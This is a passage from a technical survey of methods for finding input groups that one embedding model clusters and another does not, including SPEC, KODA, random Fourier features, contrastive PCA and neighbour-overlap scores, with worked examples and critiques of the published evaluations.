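A more direct approach would be to search for the subset of inputs that differs most between the models. If each input is a point in a network, and each similarity is the strength of the link between two points, then A and B give two networks on the same points. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Density Contrast Subgraphs*, study how to find the set of points whose density in one network most exceeds its density in the other.

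They consider two definitions of density. For the one called average degree, the task is to choose the subset S that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}\bigl(K_A-K_B\bigr)_{ij}$$

The subtraction avoids reporting groups just because they are dense. In one application, the points are keywords and the links show how strongly the keywords are associated in the titles of data-mining papers. "Time series" was a dense topic in the most recent ten years, but it had also been dense before. Subtracting the earlier network from the recent one instead found topics that had become popular, such as "social networks" and "matrix factorization".

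Finding the subset with the highest average degree is tractable when all links are positive. Subtraction creates negative links, and Yang and colleagues prove that these make the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Even getting within a factor of nearly n of the best answer is hard. Yang and colleagues offer heuristics that run fast in practice.

If every member of S gets the weight 1/√|S| and every other input gets 0, the weights form a vector x of length 1, and the quantity above equals xᵀ(K_A − K_B)x. The search is hard because all the non-zero weights must be equal. SPEC relaxes the search by dropping this requirement and allowing any vector of length 1, including ones with negative entries. The best x is then the top eigenvector of Λ, which standard software can compute.

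The relaxed search can give a positive top eigenvalue even when no subset scores above 0, because it allows negative weights. For images 1 to 3, searching over subsets in the direction A minus B gives a score of 2, and dividing by n gives 1/3, which equals the top eigenvalue. In the direction B minus A, no subset scores above 0 because no pair of images is more similar in B, yet the top eigenvalue is 1/6.

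The relation also gives a check, because no subset can score more than the top eigenvalue once we divide by n. If that eigenvalue is 0.050 and the 500 inputs with the largest entries score 0.048, no other subset can beat them by more than 0.002. If their score is far below the eigenvalue, or negative, the eigenvector doesn't describe a single group. To decide where to cut the sorted list, one can score the top 10, 20, 50 and so on, and keep the set with the highest score. Jalali and colleagues display the top 100 inputs for each eigenvector, which is convenient for pictures but unrelated to the group's size.

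Yang and colleagues' other definition, graph affinity, uses non-negative weights that add up to 1, which rules out mixed signs. There is always a best solution with no negative links, so every two members of its group are more similar in A than in B. The problem is still NP-hard. Graph affinity normally favours small groups, while average degree often favours large ones.

Both definitions can pick out noise. Shang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Contrast Subgraph Mining from Coherent Cores*, warn that directly maximising contrast may return a set of points with heavy noise in one network and no links in the other. They instead start from a core of points that have similar links in both networks and grow the contrasting set from there. When they compared Beijing traffic on one evening with historical averages, they found a core of usual traffic on a ring road and a contrasting set around a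 nearby stadium, where a concert was ending.

That remedy doesn't carry over directly to difference groups, because requiring a shared core would rule out a group that B scatters completely, but the warning still applies. If two models' similarities for 10,000 inputs differed only by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05, Λ would still have a top eigenvalue of about 0.001. A real group of ten inputs that B scatters gives an eigenvalue of 0.0009, so this noise would hide it.

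### Avoiding the n by n matrix

Computing all the eigenvectors of Λ directly takes a number of steps proportional to n³. In *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models*, which measures diversity using the eigenvalues of a single similarity matrix, the direct calculation was not efficient beyond a few tens of thousands of samples. Solvers that find only the leading eigenvectors are faster, but they repeatedly multiply the matrix by a list of n numbers, which takes n² steps each time. Wu and colleagues describe this as a possible bottleneck from about 20,000 inputs.

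Jalali and colleagues avoid the large matrix by using the features behind it. With cosine similarity, K_A = Φ_AΦ_Aᵀ, where Φ_A is a table whose rows are A's embeddings scaled to length 1. It has n rows and d_A columns. Writing B's matrix in the same way gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\begin{pmatrix}\Phi_A & \Phi_B\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Phi_A^\top\\ -\Phi_B^\top\end{pmatrix}$$

When two matrices are multiplied in the opposite order, the non-zero eigenvalues stay the same. Reversing the order here gives what Jalali and colleagues call the differential covariance matrix:

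$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} C_A & C_{AB}\\ -C_{AB}^\top & -C_B\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix C_A = Φ_AᵀΦ_A/n shows how A's features vary together, C_B does the same for B, and C_AB = Φ_AᵀΦ_B/n relates A's features to B's. Γ has d_A + d_B rows, regardless of the number of inputs. For 120,000 inputs and embeddings of 512 and 768 numbers, Λ has 14.4 billion entries and Γ has about 1.6 million.

The algorithm has five steps:

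1. Start with C_A, C_B and C_AB filled with zeros.
2. Pass each input through both models. If its feature vectors are a and b, add aaᵀ/n to C_A, bbᵀ/n to C_B and abᵀ/n to C_AB. The program can then discard the input, so it never needs to hold the whole dataset in memory.
3. Assemble Γ and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
4. Split each eigenvector w into the part for A's features, w_A, and the part for B's, w_B. Give every input the weight a·w_A + b·w_B. These n weights form an eigenvector of Λ.
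5. Scale the weights to length 1, sort them and inspect the inputs with the largest ones.

The six images show how the fourth step works. Let A's embeddings be (1, 0) for images 1 to 3 and (0, 1) for images 4 to 6. Let B's embeddings put images 1, 2 and 3 on separate axes and images 4 to 6 together on a fourth. Γ then has 2 + 4 = 6 rows, and its eigenvector for 1/3 is (3, 0, −1, −1, −1, 0). Image 1 gets 3 from A's features and −1 from B's, for a total of 2. Images 2 and 3 also get 2, and images 4 to 6 get 0. After scaling, the resulting vector (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0) is the eigenvector found earlier.

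The number of steps is proportional to n(d_A + d_B)² + (d_A + d_B)³. Doubling the size of the reference set, n, doubles only the first term. The number of steps grows faster with the number of features, d_A + d_B.

Γ is not symmetric, which rules out the fastest eigenvalue routines. Jalali and colleagues get round this with a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as ZᵀZ, where Z has zeros below its diagonal. They apply it to a version of Γ without the minus signs and obtain a symmetric matrix, ZDZᵀ, with the same non-zero eigenvalues as Γ. D holds a 1 for each of A's features and a −1 for each of B's. They used two RTX 4090 graphics cards for their experiments and report these times:

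| Dimension | General solver on Γ (seconds) | Cholesky method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 22 |
| 4,000 | 72 | 33 |
| 6,000 | not feasible | 47 |
| 8,000 | not feasible | 64 |
| 10,000 | not feasible | 85 |

### Random Fourier features

The reduction needs a finite list of features, but the Gaussian kernel is an inner product between infinitely long feature vectors. Random Fourier features approximate these vectors with finite ones.

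The approximation works because a Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines. If we draw the numbers in a list ω at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ, then

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\bigl[\cos(\omega\cdot(x-y))\bigr]$$

For two embeddings x and y a distance σ apart, ω·(x − y) is a standard normal random number, and its cosine averages 0.61, the correct similarity. Suppose we take only three draws, say 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3. Their cosines are 0.88, 0.36 and 0.96, which average 0.73, a poor estimate. Averaging the cosines of thousands of draws gives an accurate one.

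To turn this average into features, one uses the identity cos(s − t) = cos s cos t + sin s sin t, which separates x from y. With m draws, each embedding x gets a list of 2m numbers:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\bigl[\cos(\omega_1\cdot x),\,\sin(\omega_1\cdot x),\,\ldots,\,\cos(\omega_m\cdot x),\,\sin(\omega_m\cdot x)\bigr]$$

The inner product of two such lists is the average of m cosines, so the five-step algorithm can use the lists in place of a and b. Each model needs its own draws because the embedding lengths and bandwidths differ. Γ then has 4m rows. Jalali and colleagues used m = 2,000 in their main experiments, which gives 8,000 rows.

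The random draws add an error to each similarity. The error is zero for identical inputs, but for unrelated ones its standard deviation is about 0.71/√m, or 0.016 with 2,000 draws. The number of draws also limits how small a group one can detect. With 2,000 draws, each approximate similarity matrix has at most 4,000 non-zero eigenvalues, which still add up to 1 after division by n. These would average at least 0.00025 even if A grouped nothing. Among 120,000 inputs, a real group of 30 has an eigenvalue of the same size.

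Jalali and colleagues tested how the number of random features affects the results on MS-COCO, a collection of about 120,000 photographs of everyday scenes. With 3,000 or fewer features, the groups that distinguish CLIP from DINOv2 were inconsistent and not well separated. The groups became more consistent as they added features, and were clean at 6,000, so their usual setting of 2,000 was too low for this dataset. Users of the method would do better to add features until the groups stop changing, since the run times show that this takes little extra time.

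### Earlier methods for comparing generated data

The idea of subtracting such matrices came from work on comparing the output of generative models, such as image generators. *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024) presents a method for finding the kinds of sample that a generator produces more often than they appear in a reference collection. That method compares two sets of samples using one embedding, whereas SPEC compares two embeddings using one set of inputs.

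With two sets of samples, one can subtract the covariance matrices, C_X − ηC_Y, because both sets have the same features. Subtracting the similarity matrices would be meaningless, since row 5 of one and row 5 of the other refer to different images. The factor η sets how many times as frequent a kind of sample must be in the first set as in the second to count as novel. If 10% of a generator's images show lighthouses, compared with 4% in the reference collection, and lighthouses form a tight and separate cluster, the eigenvalue is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 when η = 1. It falls to 0.02 when η = 2 and is negative when η = 3, so the lighthouses no longer count as novel. A novelty score summarises the positive eigenvalues by their entropy, so it increases with both the total share of novel samples and their variety.

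SPEC's inputs match row by row, but the two models' features don't correspond, so SPEC subtracts the similarity matrices. The block matrix Γ has the same pattern as the one used to compute the novelty score, with samples and features exchanged.

*Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2024) used random Fourier features to make the generator comparison practical for large datasets, a technique SPEC later adopted. *PromptSplit* (2026) extended covariance subtraction to generators that respond to prompts. It combines prompt similarity with output similarity to find the categories of prompt on which two generators behave differently. None of these generator comparisons looks for difference groups in the sense used here, because one generator can produce more lighthouses than another even if every embedding places lighthouses close to the same images.

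### What the method found in animal faces and sentences

Jalali and colleagues applied SPEC to AFHQ, a collection of 5,000 faces each of cats, dogs and wild animals. They compared several image models in pairs, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAV, another model trained without labels. For each pair, they displayed the nine images with the largest entries in each of the top three eigenvectors. They also drew two-dimensional maps of the top 100 images from each of the top ten eigenvectors. These groups were more compact in the maps for the model expected to form them.

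The search for groups that DINOv2 forms and CLIP doesn't returned black cats first and black-and-white cats second. The nine pictures of black cats fit two explanations. CLIP may scatter black cats among other animals, or it may group all cats together and barely separate them by colour. In the second case, the black cats would be tight in both models, as in the example of a split group. The signs of the other cats' entries, together with the average similarity of black cats in CLIP, would help to tell the two explanations apart. The maps are weaker evidence than they look, because SPEC selects groups that are tight in one model and loose in the other, which almost guarantees some contrast between the maps.

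The images in a group may share a layout rather than a kind of object. On MS-COCO, SWAV grouped images with a grid-like layout more strongly than the models Jalali and colleagues compared it with. Searching by category label would probably have missed this difference.

For text, they had GPT-4o write 10,000 short descriptions of a person doing something with an object. Each description combined one of two genders with one of ten professions, ten emotions, ten actions and ten objects, such as firefighter, calm, climbing and guitar. They then compared CLIP's text embeddings with those of RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text. The top four groups formed by CLIP but not by RoBERTa depended on the object, and the first consisted of sentences about cameras and photography. The groups formed by RoBERTa but not by CLIP depended on profession and gender, and the first contained female firefighters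 and female carpenters. CLIP learned from captions of photographs, so a focus on visible objects is plausible.

The groups in this test are easier to check than groups of photographs, because anyone can count which attributes the sentences share. If GPT-4o chose the attributes evenly, each combination of profession and gender would appear in about 500 sentences. Female firefighters and female carpenters would then be groups of equal size with almost equal eigenvalues, so an eigenvector could mix them even if RoBERTa kept them well apart. The average similarity in RoBERTa between the two sets of sentences would show whether they are really one group.

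Jalali and colleagues also compared CLIP and RoBERTa on 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. RoBERTa more strongly grouped passages about military operations, ecology and species, historical figures, and music. CLIP more strongly grouped passages about entertainment and sport, and passages about science. The passages have no built-in attributes to count, so the group names depend on how someone interprets the passages with the largest entries.

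## Requiring that the second model does not form the group

In an earlier example, plain subtraction gave the same rank to a large group that both models form and a small group that only A forms. The large group can also rank first. Suppose both models group the same 2,000 inputs, with an average similarity of 0.98 in A and 0.97 in B. Before division by n, the difference matrix gives this group an eigenvalue of about 20. Twenty inputs that have a similarity of 1 in A but are scattered in B get an eigenvalue of 19, so they rank second. A slight mismatch in bandwidth could cause the 0.01 gap, and the top result would then have nothing to do with how the models group the data.

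de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, found a similar bias when subtracting the covariance matrices of two datasets. They simulated data with 100 dimensions and doubled the size of two minor ones in one dataset. With 100,000 samples, subtraction found the two dimensions. With 1,000 samples it failed, because the sampling error in the largest dimensions exceeded the real change in the small ones.

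At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu and colleagues presented an alternative to subtraction called Kernel Optimization for Discrepancy Analysis (KODA). It looks for the strongest group in A, subject to a limit ε on how strongly B may form it:

$$\max_{x}\; x^\top K_A x \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x^\top K_B x \le \varepsilon, \quad \|x\|=1$$

We call xᵀK_Ax the A-score of a direction x, and xᵀK_Bx its B-score. If x puts equal weight on m inputs, each score is 1 + (m − 1)s, where s is the average pairwise similarity of those inputs under that model. The score is m for a perfectly tight group (s = 1) and falls to 1 for a completely scattered one (s = 0), where only each input's similarity with itself contributes.

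### How the limit becomes a weighted subtraction

Wu and colleagues show that the best direction must satisfy two conditions, provided that some direction has a B-score strictly below ε:

$$(K_A-\lambda K_B)\,x=\nu x, \qquad \lambda\,(x^\top K_B x-\varepsilon)=0, \qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The number λ is the penalty on each unit of B-score. The first condition makes x an eigenvector of K_A − λK_B, with eigenvalue ν. The second condition means that either the B-score equals the limit or λ is 0, which happens when the B-score of A's own top eigenvector is already within the limit. SPEC, the plain subtraction method, fixes λ at 1 in advance and sets no limit on the B-score.

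KODA searches over λ instead. For each value, it computes the leading eigenvector of K_A − λK_B and that eigenvector's B-score. Among the eigenvectors that meet the limit, it keeps the one with the highest A-score. The leading eigenvector is enough because it maximises the A-score minus λ times the B-score, so no direction with an equal or lower B-score has a higher A-score. Its B-score never rises as λ rises, so KODA can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search range.

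SPEC's shortcut for avoiding the n by n matrix still works, with the lower half of the block matrix Γ multiplied by λ. The program computes the covariance blocks once and reuses them for every λ.

### A large shared group against a small unshared one

Suppose we have seven inputs in two groups. G1 has five inputs, with pairwise similarity 1 in model A and 0.5 in model B. G2 has two inputs, with similarity 1 in A and 0 in B. Inputs from different groups have similarity 0 in both models.

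Equal weights on G1 give an A-score of 5 and a B-score of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Equal weights on G2 give 2 and 1. There are also directions whose weights cancel within G1, such as +1 on one member and −1 on another, scaled to length 1. We can call these contrasts. Their A-score is 0, because A finds the members identical, and their B-score is 0.5. All of these are eigenvectors of both matrices, so their eigenvalues for K_A − λK_B are easy to list:

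| λ | G1 (5 − 3λ) | G2 (2 − λ) | Contrasts within G1 (−0.5λ) | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | G1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | G1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | G1 and G2 tie |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | G2 |
| 5 | −10 | −3 | −2.5 | Contrasts within G1 |

Subtraction with λ = 1 ranks G1 first, with a score of 2 against 1 for G2, although B also partly forms G1. The constrained search with ε = 1 returns G2, because G1's B-score of 3 is over the limit and G2's B-score of 1 just meets it. Subtraction ranks G2 first only when λ exceeds 1.5, which is G1's advantage in A-score divided by its excess in B-score, (5 − 2)/(3 − 1).

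A much smaller change in λ is often enough. For the group of 2,000 at the start of this section, raising λ from 1 to 1.01 cuts the eigenvalue from 20 to about 0.6. The eigenvalue of the twenty scattered inputs stays at 19.

The eigenvalue no longer measures a group's size once λ differs from 1. For example, G2 is a real difference group even though its eigenvalue is 0 at λ = 2, so it is better to read the two scores instead.

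With ε = 1.2, the exact solution is a blend with 90% of the squared weight on G2 and 10% on G1, and its A-score is 2.3. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows that such blends always arise between neighbouring solutions when the two matrices share their eigenvectors. Here the blend is a leading eigenvector only at exactly λ = 1.5, so a search that tries a series of λ values will probably skip it and return G2 alone, which has a slightly lower A-score but is easier to interpret.

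### Why not choose λ directly?

The weighted difference is older than KODA. Abid and colleagues used it to find patterns that are strong in one dataset and weak in another. In one example, the first dataset contained handwritten digits pasted onto photographs of grass, and the second contained plain photographs of grass. They tried 40 weights between 0.1 and 1,000, grouped the ones that gave similar results, and showed the user one result from each group. They proved that varying the weight recovers every best trade-off between the two datasets.

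The user still has to pick one of those results. de Oliveira and colleagues tried this on photographs of happy and angry faces, with neutral faces of the same people for comparison. A weight of 1.7 separated happy faces from angry ones, but a weight of 0.2 separated the faces by skin colour, which can't distinguish the two sets because both show the same people. The skin-colour clusters were cleaner, so a user without labels could easily have preferred them. In one of their simulations, a weight of 2.6 worked while 2.2 and 3.0 both failed.

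De Oliveira and colleagues' own solution uses division. One version maximises the ratio of the two variances, which needs no weight. In the seven-input example, the ratio of A-score to B-score is 5/3 for G1 and 2 for G2, so G2 ranks first. But they first have to remove directions where the denominator is close to zero, because the ratio becomes very large there. Ratios also largely ignore size. A group of m inputs with similarity 1 in A and 0.5 in B has a ratio of 2m/(m + 1), which stays below 2 however large m is, so the group can never outrank a single pair that B separates.

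KODA's limit is easier to reason about than a weight because it refers to a quantity one can calculate for a hypothetical group. The remaining difficulty is choosing ε.

### Choosing ε

By default, Wu and colleagues set ε to the median eigenvalue of K_B. In the seven-input example those eigenvalues are 0.5 four times, 1 twice and 3 once, so the median is 0.5. This is also the smallest eigenvalue, and only the contrasts within G1 have a B-score that low. Their A-score is 0. The default would therefore return a direction that describes no group in A at all, even though G2 is there to be found. (The eigenvector conditions don't strictly apply either, because no direction has a B-score below 0.5.)

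The same problem arises in larger examples. In the B-score of a direction without negative weights, the squared weights add up to 1, and the other terms can't be negative because a Gaussian kernel gives no negative similarities. The score is therefore at least 1, so any ε below 1 rules out every plain group, including one that B scatters completely.

The directions that remain have mixed signs, and some of them have high A-scores. Suppose that in the earlier example of 200 cats, B is now the model that groups them all together and A is the one that separates the 100 black cats from the 100 white ones. Positive weights on the black cats and negative weights on the white ones give an A-score of 100. The weights cancel in B, so the B-score is 0 and the direction passes any limit. A real difference group of 100 cats that B scatters has the same A-score but a B-score of 1. A strict limit therefore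 favours splits, where A divides a group that B keeps whole. Checking the signs and the average similarity in B is as necessary here as with SPEC.

*Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (Tu, Foss and Zhao, 2021) poses the same kind of constrained problem for two datasets and fixes the limit at 1. The method scales every feature to variance 1, so pure noise has variance 1 in every direction, and it requires a pattern to explain no more than that in the comparison dataset. For similarity matrices, the counterpart of pure noise is a model that represents all inputs as unrelated. Every direction then has a B-score of 1, so 1 is a sensible floor for ε.

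As a working value it is usually too strict, because real models give unrelated inputs some similarity. A hundred inputs with an average similarity of 0.05 in B have a B-score of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. It makes more sense to decide what should count as loose and calculate the limit from that:

$$\varepsilon = 1+(m-1)\,s$$

For groups of about 100 inputs with an average similarity in B of at most 0.1, ε should be 10.9. The same ε would also allow a group of 20 with an average similarity of 0.52, even though B clearly forms that group to some degree. A fixed ε is always more lenient with small groups, so the results still need to be filtered by average similarity.

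If ε is defined as a quantile of the eigenvalues, its value with random Fourier features can also depend heavily on whether the software counts the zero eigenvalues. With 16,000 inputs and 6,000 features, at least 10,000 of the 16,000 eigenvalues are zero, so the median of all of them is zero. The other 6,000 average 2.7.

Tu and colleagues also allow several comparison datasets, each with its own limit. They looked for what is distinctive about frightened faces in photographs of seven emotions. Setting a separate limit for each of the other six emotions distinguished the emotions better than pooling the six into one comparison set. This extension would also suit model comparison, where subtracting λ₁K_B + λ₂K_C from K_A would search for groups that model A forms but neither B nor a third model C does.

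### Later directions and overlapping groups

To find more groups, KODA repeats the search and requires each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. If U is a matrix whose columns are the directions found so far, it computes P = I − UUᵀ, replaces K_A with PK_AP and K_B with PK_BP, and solves the same problem again. Without this step, it would find the first group every time. Each round can select a different λ.

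This works well for groups with no members in common, since their directions are at right angles anyway. Overlapping groups are a problem. Suppose A forms a group of black cats, images 1 to 4, and a group of cats on sofas, images 3 to 6, so images 3 and 4 belong to both. If the first direction is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)/2, the second ought to be (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)/2, but the two are not at right angles. The nearest direction that KODA may return is

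$$(-1,\,-1,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,2)/\sqrt{12}$$

Images 3 and 4 now have half the weight of images 5 and 6, although all four show cats on sofas. Images 1 and 2, which don't belong to the group, have weights of the same size as images 3 and 4 but with the opposite sign. A reader who looks only at the top images would therefore miss images 3 and 4, and ignoring the signs would wrongly add images 1 and 2.

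SPEC has the same weakness, because the eigenvectors of a single symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. De Oliveira and colleagues offer their method with and without the requirement. A simple fix is to treat the top few inputs of a later direction as seeds and rank all other inputs by their average similarity to those seeds in A. Images 3 and 4 would then return to the sofa group.

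KODA also returns as many directions as the user requests, even if fewer groups exist. In the seven-input example with ε = 1, every direction left after G2 has an A-score of at most 1, a score that any single input reaches. A direction with an A-score near 1 is therefore not a group, and the search can stop there.

### Pairs of images and captions

Models such as CLIP embed both images and text, and a user may want to know how two such models group captioned photographs. For each model, Wu and colleagues multiply the similarity of two images by the similarity of their captions:

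$$k\bigl((u,v),(u',v')\bigr)=k_{\text{image}}(u,u')\;k_{\text{text}}(v,v')$$

Here u and v are the embeddings of an image and its caption. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.9 and their captions have a similarity of 0.1, the image-caption pairs have a similarity of 0.09. The pairs have a high similarity only when both the images and the captions match. The resulting n by n matrix can replace K_A or K_B without any other change to the search.

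Wu, Zhang and Farnia (2025), in *Fusing Cross-modal and Uni-modal Representations*, also used a product of kernels, but to combine two models. In their example, neither CLIP nor DINOv2 fully separated images of two dog breeds and two kinds of traffic sign into the four classes. The product of the two models' similarities did separate them, because it is low for any two images that either model represents as dissimilar.

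The difficulty is the number of features. A product kernel needs one feature for every combination of a feature from the first kernel and a feature from the second. For embeddings of 512 and 768 numbers that makes 393,216, far too many for the block matrix. The 2025 fusion method reduces them with random projections. KODA uses joint random Fourier features instead. Each draw consists of one random list ω for images and another, η, for text, and contributes two features:

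$$\cos(\omega\cdot u+\eta\cdot v), \qquad \sin(\omega\cdot u+\eta\cdot v)$$

For two pairs, the inner product of these features is cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, where a = ω·(u − u′) and b = η·(v − v′). Because ω and η are drawn independently and the sines average to zero, the inner product averages to the image kernel times the text kernel. With r draws, each pair gets 2r features, however long the embeddings are.

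Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this approximation. With 3,000 draws, the approximate matrix divided by n differs from the true one by at most 0.126 (the square root of the summed squared errors), with 95% probability. Their guarantee for the leading eigenvectors depends on this error divided by the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, so it is uninformative unless the gap exceeds 0.126. For a tight, isolated group, this means the group must contain roughly 13% of the reference set. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee doesn't cover rare groups.

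Multiplication also makes results harder to attribute. A group may be loose in B because of B's image encoder, its text encoder or both, so one should calculate the average similarity in each separately. The product also never compares an image with its own caption, so rotating all of a model's text embeddings would ruin its ability to match captions to images but leave every value of the product kernel unchanged.

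### Comparisons on MS-COCO

Wu and colleagues ran KODA on the captioned photographs of MS-COCO, with CLIP as model B. They used OpenCLIP, BLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 in turn as model A. BLIP's training included machine-generated captions, and the two SigLIP models use a different training objective from CLIP's. Each comparison found different image-caption pairs. Wu and colleagues also reversed the comparisons with BLIP and OpenCLIP to find groups that CLIP forms more strongly. In addition, they compared SigLIP directly with OpenCLIP.

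They judged these groups mainly by looking at the top pairs and at two-dimensional maps. The groups were noisier and less coherent when they compared SigLIP and OpenCLIP on images alone than on images and captions together. They take this as a sign that the differences lie in how the models align images with text. The product kernel doesn't measure that alignment, though, so a simpler explanation is that captions add information about content and make the groups cleaner. They also ran a retrieval test, which gives more direct evidence about alignment, and fine-tuned CLIP on groups that KODA selected.

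They measure the disagreement by dividing a direction's A-score by its B-score, a ratio called the generalised Rayleigh quotient. They plot this quotient against the strictness of the limit, setting ε to the 0.1 quantile of B's eigenvalues, then the 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. The curves show the top direction and the averages of the top three and top five. They compared DINOv2 with CLIP on the animal faces of AFHQ, and included SPEC for comparison. At the strictest setting, the quotient of KODA's top direction was about 20 times that of SPEC's, and KODA scored higher at every level they report.

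This comparison favours KODA by design, because KODA caps the quotient's denominator while SPEC maximises a difference. The strictest setting is also where mixed signs are most likely. The split between black and white cats has a quotient of 100/0, while the quotient of a plain group of m inputs can't exceed m under a Gaussian kernel. A quotient 20 times as high could therefore mean that KODA found groups whose inputs CLIP places far apart, or that it found splits of groups whose inputs CLIP places close together. Average similarities within each group would distinguish these cases.

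At the 1.0 quantile, ε equals the largest eigenvalue of K_B, so the limit excludes nothing and the exact solution is A's top eigenvector. Its quotient can't be higher than SPEC's, because SPEC's direction has at least as large a difference between the scores and its B-score is no higher. Any lead for KODA at that end of the curve must come from how the software applies the limit or searches for λ.

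### The dog-breed check

Wu and colleagues also tested KODA on a case where the correct groups were known. They computed Gaussian similarity matrices for DINOv2 and CLIP on ImageNet photographs of dog breeds and subtracted one matrix from the other. They treated the three breeds with the largest total mismatch as the correct groups. They then ran KODA on the same photographs without the breed labels, and its top three directions corresponded closely to those three breeds.

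The reference answer is computed from the same similarities that KODA analyses, so an unsuitable kernel or bandwidth would distort both in the same way. The check shows that the search recovers strong differences present in the matrices and that these correspond to breeds, which a search without labels was not guaranteed to find. It gives no evidence that KODA improves on subtraction, because the correct answer was itself computed by subtraction. Testing for an improvement would require a planted case like G1 and G2, where a method could pick a large shared group over a small unshared one.

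### Sensitivity to the settings

Wu and colleagues varied three settings on MS-COCO, one at a time. When comparing SigLIP with OpenCLIP, they tried 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 random features. The groups became cleaner and better separated with each increase, so they chose 3,000. They didn't try more than that, so additional features might have improved the groups further.

For the same pair of models, they tried reference sets of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 pairs. The smaller sets already showed the main structure, but the groups varied more. At 16,000 pairs the groups were highly stable. This fits their theorem that the error shrinks as the reference set grows. The third setting was the kernel, and switching between Gaussian and cosine changed the groups, as noted earlier.

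In all three cases they compared pictures of the top pairs by eye and didn't count how many members two runs shared. They varied ε only for the quotient curves, which don't show whether the same inputs stay in the groups as the limit changes. In a set of seven inputs, ε determines whether the search returns G1, G2 or nothing useful, so a user should run KODA at several limits above 1 and compare the members of the groups directly.

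## Comparing each input's nearest neighbours in the two models

SPEC and KODA search for a whole group at once, and both depend on a kernel. A simpler approach is to take one input at a time, list its nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear in both lists. For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings, and 11 reported doing something like this by hand, picking particular objects and comparing their nearest neighbours. Many were uneasy about their choices. Some picked words or proteins that they already expected to differ, which made surprises unlikely, and others worried about appearing to cherry-pick.

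### Neighbour overlap

The Embedding Comparator, the interactive tool that came out of these interviews, avoids the choice by scoring every object. If N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B, the score is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

$$J(i) = \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{|N_A(i)\cup N_B(i)|}$$

The overlap score is 1 when an input's two sets of neighbours are identical and 0 when they have no members in common. The two models' embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions and don't need to be aligned first.

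In the six-image example, A holds images 1 to 3 together and B scatters them. Suppose that with k = 2 the neighbours are as follows:

| Image | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 1 |

Image 2 keeps one of its two neighbours but scores only 1/3, because the union contains three images. Jaccard scores therefore tend to be lower than the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. With the tool's default of k = 50, a score of 0.40 means about 29 shared neighbours and a score of 0.18 means about 15.

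Boggust and colleagues sort the objects by score and show the most and least similar ones first. In one case study, they compared general-purpose word embeddings with a copy that a researcher had trained further to judge whether film reviews were positive. The neighbours of "bore" changed from words like "carry" to words like "dull". Numbers from 2 to 4 moved towards negative words and numbers from 6 to 9 towards positive ones, while 15 and 100 hardly changed. One would expect this pattern from reviews that give marks out of ten.

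They also tested the tool on 15 people with experience of embeddings, who compared word embeddings from books of 1800–1810 with ones from 1990–2000. Each person spent half the session with the tool and half in a programming notebook with ready-made code for plotting embeddings and listing neighbours. The study counted an insight whenever someone remarked that a word or type of word had a meaningfully similar or different representation in the two models. On average, people reached their first insight in 1 minute 16 seconds with the tool and 8 minutes 13 seconds in the notebook, and they had 10.7 insights with the tool and 4.1 in the notebook. In the notebook, nine participants guessed which words might have changed and looked those up. A remark didn't have to be correct to count, so the study is better evidence that sorting speeds people up than that their conclusions are right.

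### Comparing whole rows of the similarity matrix

Neighbour overlap gives the 50th neighbour as much weight as the first and ignores the 51st. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, avoid the cut-off by comparing similarities to all inputs. Their score, pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA), is the cosine of the angle between row i of K_A and row i of K_B:

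$$\mathrm{PNKA}(i) = \frac{K_A[i]\cdot K_B[i]}{\|K_A[i]\|\;\|K_B[i]\|}$$

They use inner products of centred embeddings as the similarities. For the six images, centring turns row 1 of K_A into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and row 1 of K_B into (1, 0, 0, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3). The inner product of these rows is 1 and their lengths are 1.22 and 1.15, so image 1 scores 0.71. Images 2 and 3 also score 0.71, and images 4 to 6 score 1.

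PNKA can reveal a small disagreement that barely changes an overall score. In the earlier example, where B scatters one of a hundred groups of ten inputs, CKA was 0.996. PNKA is about 0.34 for each of the ten scattered inputs and almost exactly 1 for the other 990.

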